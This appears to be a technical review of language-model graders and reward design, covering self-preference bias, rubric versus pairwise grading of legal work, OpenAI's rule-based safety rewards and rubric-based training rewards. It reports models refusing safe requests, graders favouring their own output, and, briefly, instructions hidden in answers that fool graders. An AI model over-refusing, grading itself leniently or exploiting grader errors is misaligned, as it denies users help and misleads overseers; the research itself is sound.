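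The accuracy lost by grading several items in one call seems to depend on the length of the material. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed changes on research reports when a call contained several items. On coding records, all six models they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than 10 points. Rao and Callison-Burch graded shorter texts, such as essays and chat replies, with the items separate and then together, and reached the same conclusions about their graders.

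Pan and colleagues report that grading checklist items separately was more accurate than grading the whole checklist at once, and that asking for explicit reasoning also helped. But their benchmark favours separate grading. They first had four models grade whole checklists and discarded every item on which the models agreed, which removed the items that whole-checklist grading most easily got right. They then took the labels for the remaining items from item-by-item grading.

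### Wording

Small changes to the instructions can change a grader's accuracy as much as switching models. Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a strict one that required explicit and complete fulfilment. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that allowed equivalent wording lowered the scores of five of the six models. No prompt was best for all six, so a developer who changes graders has to test the prompt again.

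Clearer items should help if the clarification matches how people read them. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks without seeing any human labels. Five graders then agreed more with one another but no more with people. A model rewriting an ambiguous guideline can choose an interpretation that fits how other models read it but differs from the one the human annotators used. A developer who measures only agreement among graders would mistake this for progress.

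### Graders that favour their own answers

Models tend to rate their own writing too highly. A yes/no item leaves less room for this than a score from 1 to 10, and Pombal and colleagues tested whether it removes the bias. Twelve models wrote responses and graded everyone's, using items that a program could check: instructions such as "no commas" from the IFEval benchmark, and unit tests from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of items that model $G$'s responses fail but grader $J$ marks as met. Then

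$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the grader is no more lenient with its own output than with that of others. On LiveCodeBench, most of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 still graded 97% of all items there correctly, but it made mistakes far more often on its own code. On IFEval, all but one of the ratios were above 1, though only two were significantly so.

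A strong model's failures may simply be harder to spot. When the team compared only responses of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio ranged from 7 to 15 in the three harder groups and fell to 0 in the easiest. Favouritism may explain what remains, but a model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while grading. Either way, the developer has a grader that approves the errors its own model family tends to make.

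A majority vote of five graders from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4. No program can supply the right verdicts on HealthBench, so the team used such a panel as the reference there. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. Both Llama 4 models, however, were harder on their own answers than on those of other families. Items about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than items about accuracy.

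Pairwise comparison produced significantly more self-preference on IFEval than item-by-item grading did, possibly because it compares the grader's own response directly with another model's. But the rubric itself doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, and removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference either.

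### What a list of items leaves out

A response about a minor burn could meet all three items from the first-aid rubric (cold water, when to see a doctor, plain words) and then recommend covering the burn with butter. An item-by-item grader would give it full marks, but anyone asked only whether the advice is good would probably object. Items direct the grader's attention to what their writer expected, and good professional work often has qualities that experts recognise but find hard to list.

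Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most striking evidence for this objection in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience, 11 from two large US firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI. The lawyers judged work on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark of the legal AI company Harvey, which also supplied expert-written rubrics. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

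One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the documents. The team told it to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance, and then tested how well each method recovered that order.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
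| Tasks on which "excellent" came out above "intermediate" | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations exaggerate how much individual judgments differ between the two methods, because they pool about 17 lawyers per task and method. A majority of 17 independent judges is right 93% of the time if each judge is right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. Each task also has only three levels to rank, so swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The pairwise method's advantage of 12.7 percentage points on single comparisons is still statistically solid, and all eight models tested as graders also did better with pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of pairwise comparisons and 46.5% of rubric comparisons.

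One reason for the gap is that the items rarely distinguished better documents from worse ones. When an "excellent" document was compared with an "intermediate" one on individual items, 75.4% of comparisons were ties, 14.1% favoured the better document and 10.5% favoured the worse one. Of the 84 items the team examined from five of the rubrics, 80% concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. If an item only checks whether a memo covers a clause, a memo that analyses the clause better gets no extra credit.

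Deductions made the problem worse when GPT-5.4 did the grading. Its average award for positive items rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 points across the three levels, but its deductions also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were almost flat. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference for the human graders.

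Length explains much of the success of pairwise comparison. The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the lower-level documents to be longer than the "excellent" ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. They had preferred the "excellent" document 70.3% of the time, and now did so 43.7% of the time. If length helps the longer document by an amount $L$ and all other differences help the "excellent" one by $Q$, then

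$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the preference beyond chance went with length, and between documents of equal length the lawyers would have chosen the "excellent" one 57.0% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The confidence interval is also wide: the share of the preference not tied to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Nor is all of $L$ necessarily bias, since a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis.

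### When items help

In RubricBench, where human-written items helped judges so much, the worse response was often the longer one. An overall judgment that favours longer responses gets such pairs wrong, and items that name the real requirements correct it. In *JudgmentBench*, the longer response was almost always the better one, so the same preference gave the right answer. Neither benchmark shows how the methods compare when length and quality are unrelated.

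The comparison also depends on how the responses differ. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, objects that the three levels in *JudgmentBench* raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics capture that. Yang and colleagues partly answered this by testing GPT-5.4 on documents with mixed levels, such as strong analysis with weak precision. It favoured the better document in 58% of pairwise comparisons and 45% of rubric comparisons. But those documents still came from instructions about general qualities, so the test doesn't cover cases such as two memos where only one mentions a deadline. The review also notes that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and a rubric that ties on three-quarters of its comparisons needs revising before it can represent the method.

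Another advantage of items for training is that they show why one response scored higher, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge a preference can't do. Rubric-based graders can still be fooled by instructions hidden in an answer, and *SoK* reports that 56.9% of these attacks succeeded. The two methods can also be combined. On US law exams, a model that compared answers in pairs using the rubric did as well as one that scored each answer against it.

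## Rule-based rewards: weights fitted to a written policy

OpenAI designed its rule-based rewards for the narrower job of grading refusals, which are much shorter than legal memos and have faults that are easier to name, such as lecturing the user or giving the forbidden instructions anyway. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used them in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

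Mu and colleagues published the method in 2024, with code and a simplified example policy. The policy ranks kinds of response, and software finds weights that reproduce the ranking. The models in the experiments are long out of date, so the comparisons between training methods are now more interesting than the scores.

### From a policy to a ranking

The method starts from a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which specifies how the model should respond to each category. The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area includes requests that the model should answer. For example, the model should refuse to write malware but summarise a news report about a crime. Without such categories, a model could learn to refuse anything that mentions a sensitive subject.

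The behaviour policy has three response types: hard refusal, soft refusal and compliance. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, acknowledges how the user feels and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods of self-harm.

Mu and colleagues then wrote 21 yes/no items, which they call propositions. The behaviour policy gives each item a role that can differ between response types, as in these five examples.

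| Item | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an inability to comply | required | desired | no fixed role |
| Encourages professional help | undesired | required | no fixed role |
| Judges the user | unacceptable | unacceptable | no fixed role |
| Refers to a safety policy | undesired | undesired | undesired |
| Contains disallowed content | disallowed | disallowed | disallowed |

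Encouraging professional help counts against a hard refusal but is required in a soft one. The grader answers the same question in both cases, and the policy determines whether "yes" is good or bad.

Rules then combine the items to sort responses into five classes. An ideal response has everything the policy asks for and nothing it forbids. The next class has the right behaviour but small faults of style. The other three classes are for responses with the wrong behaviour that still make sense, responses that don't follow from the conversation, and responses that contain disallowed content.

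These documents contain most of the value choices, but the paper treats the design of good policies as out of scope. It assumes that the "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and produced both policies.

### Turning verdicts into features

For each item, the grader gets a prompt that describes the policy and gives a few worked examples. It can answer only "yes" or "no", and the software records the probability of "yes". OpenAI used a model it had trained only to be helpful as the grader, because that model was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

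To tune the prompts, the researchers generated 518 responses and labelled the items by hand: 268 for requests the model should answer, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. They then reworded each prompt until the grader made few mistakes. An improved prompt applies to all the training data at once, so people don't have to relabel anything.

Larger graders were much more accurate. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes. The largest, comparable to GPT-4, had an average accuracy of 93.6%. The others, trained with about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its computing power, averaged 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. The smallest did worse than random guessing, and the results for single items suggest why. On whether a response states an inability to comply, the smallest grader was right 5.6% of the time and the next smallest 94.4%. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if one grader always answered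 "yes" and the other always "no". The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 82.9% on whether a response fully complies to 99.6% on threatening language.

When OpenAI trained models with verdicts from larger graders, safety stayed about the same, but the models refused fewer safe requests. A weak grader could therefore have passed a test of safety alone.

The formula uses the items' probabilities as features, along with a probability for each of the five classes. The software calculates each class probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant items, then rescaling so that the five classes add up to 1. Suppose an ideal refusal had only three conditions, and the grader gave 0.95 for the apology, 0.98 for the statement of inability and 0.90 for the absence of judgmental language. The product would be 0.84. If the refusal were clearly judgmental and the last figure fell to 0.10,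 the product would drop to 0.09. A weighted sum of the separate items would fall much less, so the class features let the formula reward a combination of qualities as well as each quality alone.

With the class features included, the formula has 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

### Fitting the weights

The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

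$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward model had learned from helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests, so it had little basis for ranking refusals. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, it gave similar scores to perfect refusals, clumsy ones and responses with disallowed content.

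To fit the weights, the team needed ranked responses, and it had a language model write them to order. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the model produced four responses of different quality. If the policy called for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two with randomly chosen faults, and one with the forbidden content. The policy's rules then ranked the four, and fitting minimised the hinge loss

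$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - [R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)]\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the set of ranked pairs and $y_a$ is the response that the policy ranks higher. If the total reward puts $y_a$ ahead by at least 1, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise it adds the shortfall.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand. They gave ideal responses a weight of 1, responses with imperfect style 1/3, unacceptable and illogical responses −1/3, and responses with disallowed content −1. Suppose that the grader is certain of each response's class, the separate items have no weight, and the reward model prefers the worse response in both of these pairs.

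| Pair | Lead from the rules | Lead from the reward model | Total margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal over disallowed content | 2.00 | −0.80 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Ideal refusal over imperfect refusal | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

In the first pair, the rules more than offset the reward model's preference. The second pair is also in the right order, but the margin is too small. For its loss to be 0, the weights for ideal and imperfect refusals would have to differ by 1.5 instead of 0.67. Lowering the weight for imperfect refusals from 1/3 to −1/2 would create that gap, but imperfect refusals would then score below unacceptable ones, which have a weight of −1/3, and the loss on pairs that compare the two would rise. Multiplying every weight by 2.25 would also widen the gap to 1.5, and it would keep the classes in order.

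Widening the gap between two scores always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss a little, but it doesn't lower the hinge loss once the gap reaches 1. A second penalty, on large weights, also keeps the rules from having more influence than they need. OpenAI limits their influence because the reward model should still strongly affect qualities such as writing style.

The fitted weights are harder to interpret than the 6, 3 and 1 in the rubric for burns, because they depend on the reward model. A large weight on apologies could mean that apologies are very important under the policy, or only that the reward model gives them low scores and the rules have to compensate. A reader has to look to the ranking for the policy's priorities, and even the ranking gives only an order, since the loss uses the same margin of 1 whether the worse response is slightly wordy or explains how to build a bomb.

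Fitting about 20 weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and roughly 300 prompts per response type would have been enough. The team tested the total reward on held-out synthetic responses. With the largest grader, the reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5.2%, 23.2% and 32.7%. This test is easy for the large grader because the team had used the rule-based checks to confirm that each synthetic response had the intended traits.

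### Why the rules bypass the reward model

Sparrow and Constitutional AI both trained a reward model on judgments about their rules. Mu and colleagues instead add the rule score directly to the reward during training, because they think a reward model can learn the rules incompletely, and one of their own runs failed badly this way.

For comparison with the rule-based method, experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The first model that OpenAI trained on their ratings had a perfect safety score in the evaluation, but it also refused every safe request.

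The cause was an imbalance in the data. The instructions asked for varied responses but didn't say how many should be bad refusals, so only a third of the safe requests included a bad refusal. Good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one, and the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost the same as helpful answers. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Nobody noticed the problem until training had finished. The team fixed it by adding bad refusals from a hand-written list of about 50 and training a second model, which served as the human-data baseline in the results.

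Mu and colleagues argue that their method avoids this failure because the rules penalise a needless refusal whenever the model produces one in training. That is an advantage, but the weights are also fitted to ranked examples, and a badly chosen set could distort them too. With about 20 weights and a quick test on held-out pairs, a developer would be more likely to catch the mistake before training. The experiments don't show how much was gained by leaving out the reward model, because they include no reward model trained on the same synthetic rankings, which had the balance that the annotators' data lacked.

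### The 2024 experiment

The main experiment compared three ways of training a GPT-4-sized model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. The first model learned only from helpfulness data. The second also had the corrected human safety ratings, and the third had the rule-based reward and the synthetic ideal responses.

Researchers on the team then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The last column comes from a separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the responses.

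| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 | WildChat responses judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The model trained with human ratings produced nothing disallowed but refused about one safe request in seven. When a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and said it couldn't assist. The rule-based model explained that no strategy is perfect and discussed the factors involved.

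The 5.4-point lead over human ratings is well outside the margin of error. The lead over helpfulness training is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance. The WildChat test, where the difference is almost 10 points, gives better evidence that the rules made the model safer.

F1 also counts disallowed content and needless refusals as equally bad, which is a value choice. A developer who considered one dangerous answer worse than ten needless refusals would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

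The paper also reports an automated evaluation, in which the rule-based model scored 94.4, the human-ratings model 91.1 and the helpfulness model 92.1. The evaluation partly overlaps with the training signal because the same grader answers the same items. It used new prompts and plain yes/no verdicts without the fitted weights, but a model that had learned to exploit a mistake by the grader would still benefit from that mistake. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated, so the human judgments and Llama Guard's verdicts deserve more weight.

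Further tests trained a smaller model but kept the large grader and reward model. Because the fit accounts for the reward model's preferences, the rules could correct reward models with different faults. Adding the rules raised F1 from 85.7 to 93.9 with the overcautious reward model trained on human ratings, and from 87.7 to 94.2 with one trained on outdated safety data. The human baseline reached an F1 of only 81.5 when limited to 518 rated responses, the number hand-labelled for the rule-based method, which reached 94.1. This comparison is rough because the 518 ratings came from different annotators.

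### Fitted and hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also used the same smaller model to test hand-set weights. They trained it once with the class weights from the worked example and once with those weights multiplied by 10. Refusal style is the share of hard-refusal prompts on which the response had exactly the style the policy requires.

| Weights | F1 | Refusal style |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.1 | 76.7% |
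| Hand-set | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, multiplied by 10 | 92.9 | 67.5% |

According to the paper, hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than fitted ones but could make the model safer. With the weights multiplied by 10, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings and refused far fewer safe requests. The headings in the appendix table contradict this description, so the safety and refusal columns appear to be swapped for these runs, though F1 is the same either way.

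The three F1 scores are within about one standard error of each other, so fitting did not clearly improve the overall result, though it changed the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Fitting also meant the team did not have to guess how strong the rules should be, and that strength had a large effect on style. Multiplying every weight by 10 leaves the order of the classes unchanged, but it raises the reward gap between an ideal refusal and an imperfect one from 0.67 to 6.7. Differences in the reward model's scores can easily outweigh a gap of 0.67, which probably explains why only 2.9% of refusals had the right style with the smaller weights.

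The team also saw a clear trade-off between safety and needless refusals when it changed the ratio of training prompts calling for refusal to those calling for an answer. Soft refusals had poor style at first, when the model saw about a quarter as many prompts calling for them as safe prompts. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts to match improved the style without harming the other safety measures. A developer can therefore change what a model learns without adjusting the reward weights, and someone who inspects only the reward formula won't see the change.

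Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour that people can break into explicit, easily judged items. A high-quality essay is harder to define, so they suggest using rules to enforce requirements such as avoiding slang, and human preferences to judge qualities such as coherence. They also warn that moving safety judgments from people to a language model reduces human supervision and may amplify the model's biases.

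### A new policy for GPT-5

OpenAI has since replaced the policy that these rules enforced. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on rule-based rewards, describe GPT-5's safety training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that refusal decisions based on a request's apparent intent are brittle. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral terms how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

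Under the new policy, the model should give as much help as it safely can. The reward has two parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is how well the response follows the safety policy and $h$ is how helpful it is. A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets no reward, however helpful it is. If a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a refusal with useful alternatives has 0.5, and both are perfectly safe, the second earns five times the reward. The 2024 rules would have ranked the bare refusal higher, because they required a hard refusal to contain only an apology and a statement that the model can't help.

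Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They found that the new training made responses safer when a request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same. The model's remaining failures were less severe, and its safe responses were more helpful.

The new formula has no item weights to fit or inspect. The safety score covers the whole policy for a category, and the helpfulness score covers both direct answers and useful alternatives, so much of the weighing happens inside the models that produce the scores. OpenAI gained a more flexible policy but lost some of the detail that the 21 items showed.

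### Safety rewards without fitted weights

Several later safety rewards kept separate graded parts but left out the fitting. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) says that it follows the style of Mu and colleagues. Its developers set all the values by hand in a formula with five parts:

$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

The safety reward $R_s$ is at most 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on sensitive ones. The compliance reward $R_c$ adds 1.0 for answering a sensitive prompt, and $P_r$ subtracts 0.4 for each faulty safety-rule lookup. The multiplier $P_h$ sets the whole reward to 0 if the model fakes a lookup, and $P_f$ penalises bad formatting.

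Hand-set values are easy to check, and these score an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt twice as high as a safe refusal. The refusal earns 0.5 for safety and nothing for compliance, while the unsafe answer earns nothing for safety and 1.0 for compliance. Unsafe answers to such prompts may be rare, but a hinge loss on ranked examples would have exposed the problem if the examples had included such a pair.

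In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) let the rules vary between pairs of responses. From 400 safety rules written by GPT-4, they kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair, a small model called the Rule Adapter picks five rules, favouring those on which the two responses differ most and those related to the prompt. Llama 3 70B scores both responses on these rules, and the one with the higher unweighted average is labelled as preferred. The team then trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs labelled this way, a step that Mu and colleagues had skipped.

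This reward model scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and ranked first on its safety leaderboard in January 2025. The model it started from scored 92.7. Choosing five rules at random for each pair gave 93.3, using all 100 rules gave 93.9, and having GPT-4 choose the five gave 92.8.

The gain came mostly from a stronger preference for refusals. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2% on questions that a model shouldn't answer, but fell from 96.4% to 93.2% on safe questions that contain alarming words. Relabelling human preference data with the same method also improved results on refusals and worsened them on safe questions.

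Li and colleagues also prove that the rules with the largest differences between two responses are the most informative about which response is truly better. The proof assumes that larger differences are better evidence, which can be false. For example, one response might be much ruder, while the other contains a slightly more dangerous detail. The rule about rudeness is more likely to be among the five chosen, although most people would care more about the danger. The five chosen rules get equal weight, the other 95 get none, and no written policy determines which rules are chosen.

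The most recent of these rewards uses fixed weights and shows that their ratio can affect training itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o graded each response from 0 to 1 on four qualities: whether the reasoning identified the danger in the request, whether the response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful. With $R_1$ to $R_4$ for these scores, the reward is

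$$R = R_1 + \alpha_1 R_2 + \alpha_2 R_3 + \alpha_3 R_4$$

When the three adjustable weights were in the ratio 1:4:1 or 1:1:4, training became noticeably unstable and the final results were worse. Equal weights gave steady training and the best scores on two safety benchmarks. The paper doesn't establish why. A weight of 4 raises one quality's share of the maximum score from a quarter to four-sevenths, so a single mistaken verdict is more likely to change the ranking of the four responses that the team sampled for each prompt. The larger weight doesn't simply make the updates larger, because the team trained with GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores within each group.

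This is weak evidence that equal weights are best in general. Both benchmarks measure only safety, so they can't show whether a heavier weight on usefulness produced more useful answers. The four qualities also overlap. The grader's instructions for scoring harmful content reserve half of the score for responses that are also useful, so usefulness counts for more than the equal weights suggest.

Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a quality no weight. With the full reward, their 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 98.4% of 250 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The figure fell to 66.4% without the score for harmful content, 89.6% without the score for identifying danger, and 93.2% without the score for consistency.

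With equal weights, the model still refused an average of 47.7% of harmless requests across three benchmarks. The team reduced this to 22.3% by adding harmless prompts, with separate grading instructions, to the training data, but average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1% as a result. Under the new instructions, a response could earn credit in five equal shares, one of them for recognising the user's legitimate purpose, but any harmful content reduced its score to 0.

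## Rubrics and checklists as rewards: weights written with the items

OpenAI fitted its weights to one written policy and 21 items. Open-ended questions in medicine and science have no such policy. Each question needs different items, and nobody has ranked the possible answers in advance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the items for each question and judge their importance in the same pass.

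### Four labels, four numbers

GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote the items for each question from the question and a reference answer, and was instructed to produce 7 to 20. The released sets cover about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science and average only 7.5 items per question. Every item has one of four labels. "Essential" items are critical facts or safety checks, and a response that lacks one is invalid under the instructions. "Important" items cover key reasoning, "Optional" items cover helpful extras, and "Pitfall" items cover common mistakes.

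Gunjal and colleagues then assigned a weight of 1.0 to the label Essential, 0.7 to Important, 0.3 to Optional and 0.9 to Pitfall (0.8 in the paper's first version). A language model decides which facts are essential to a question, but people set the weight of "Essential" for the whole dataset. A developer who thinks optional items count too much can lower one weight, which is far less work than checking the roughly 300,000 labels.

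The explicit version of the reward is an average of the yes/no verdicts, weighted by these numbers. Suppose a rubric has two Essential items, two Important ones, one Optional one and one Pitfall, so the weights add up to 4.6. A response that misses one Essential item but satisfies everything else would be invalid under the instructions, yet it scores 3.6/4.6 = 0.78. A response that meets both Essential items and avoids the pitfall, but does nothing more, scores only 2.9/4.6 = 0.63.

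With a single item, the weight cancels and the reward is just the verdict, as in the automatic checks used for mathematics.

In the implicit version, the grader gives each response an overall rating, a whole number from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The instructions are to consider all the items holistically, and they don't specify how much to lower the rating when a response misses an Essential item.

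### The grader's own weighing scored higher

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Both models date from 2024, so how the rewards compare matters more now than the scores themselves. The medical test used 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which come with rubric items written by physicians. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives percentages from the paper's first version.

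| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| One general list of items, equal weights | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Explicit, items by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Explicit, items by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, items by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, items by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

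The best implicit results beat direct rating by a relative 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues put the largest gains at 31% and 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is uncertain because repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 5 points, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 36.0% without this training.

On HealthBench, implicit aggregation, which leaves the weighing to the grader, beat explicit aggregation by 2 points with items from GPT-4o and by 5.5 points with items from o3-mini. In this comparison, anyone using rubrics to keep the weights visible would have had to accept the worse reward.

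Gunjal and colleagues think the grader did better because it could balance the items differently for each prompt, which fixed weights can't do. An overall rating can also reflect faults that no item covers, such as the butter in the burn example. Implicit aggregation takes one call to the grader instead of one per item.

In exchange, the developer loses the record of which items a response met. Without it, nobody can compare the verdicts with a physician's, trace a low reward to a particular item, or change a weight and recalculate earlier scores.

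The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighing, because the two versions also differ in how many items the grader sees at once and in whether it answers yes/no or rates from 1 to 10. The wording of the pitfalls may have mattered too. According to a footnote, pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a "yes" earns credit. But under the instructions in the appendix, the item writer begins each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and gives it a negative weight. If the explicit formula gave such items a weight of +0.9, a response would have earned credit for leaving something out. A grader reading the whole list would see the word "Pitfall" and could work out what the item meant.

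### Removing the labels made little difference

Another set of runs varied the rubric but always used implicit aggregation. These models were trained on HealthBench conversations, so they scored higher than the models in the main comparison.

| Rubric given to the grader | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| All items, with labels | 37.2 |
| All items, without weights | 37.6 |
| No pitfalls | 38.4 |
| Essential items only | 35.6 |
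| One general list | 29.0 |

The published version reports a similar pattern, 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. Using items written for the particular prompt instead of a general list added about 8 points, but telling the grader which items mattered most produced no measurable improvement.

The grader may have ignored the labels or not needed them. An item about the most sensitive scan for a kidney stone looks more important than one about brevity even without a label. None of these runs used the explicit formula, so they don't show what would happen if a developer raised its weight for Optional items from 0.3 to 1.0. Removing the pitfalls didn't hurt results either. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls has to anticipate another model's mistakes, which is hard without human expertise.

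They also compared sources of items on HealthBench, again with implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Items from o3-mini, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written items | 34.8 |
| Items from o3-mini, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Imitating the experts' answers | 20.4 |

The 1.1-point gap between generated and human-written items is too small to show which is better. The generated items still did well, because physicians also wrote HealthBench's test items, which should have favoured the human-written rubrics. The reference answer made more difference, adding 3.9 points, and mattered more than the size of the model that wrote the items. Without reference answers, items from Qwen-7B led to a score of 31.9% and items from Qwen-72B to 32.7%, though GPT-4o's reached 34.2%.

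Generated items look much better in these results than in *RubricBench*, where replacing a model's rubric with a human one added 26 points of accuracy. The item writers in *RubricBench* had no reference answers, and its pairs were deliberately misleading. A training reward can also work with some items missing if the remaining ones push responses in roughly the right direction.

Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics make the choice of grader matter less, but their evidence is weak. With four graders of different sizes, the trained models scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with a rubric and between 22.0% and 25.4% without one, so scores varied almost as much with a rubric as without. The rubric did help the smallest grader, Qwen-7B: the model trained with it scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without.

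### Explicit and implicit aggregation on a 2026 model

The South Korean company NAVER repeated the comparison while building a medical model from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), another model, Kimi-K3, wrote the items from the conversation alone, with positive weights for good behaviour and negative weights for likely errors, and Gemma graded. The table shows the results after 200 training steps. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

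| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive training items met | 89.6% | 72.9% |

The model trained with explicit aggregation met more items in both the training rubrics and the physicians' rubrics used for testing, and its answers were about twice as long. NAVER suggests that a grader giving one overall rating stops raising it once additional items no longer change its overall judgment, while the formula adds credit for every additional item met.

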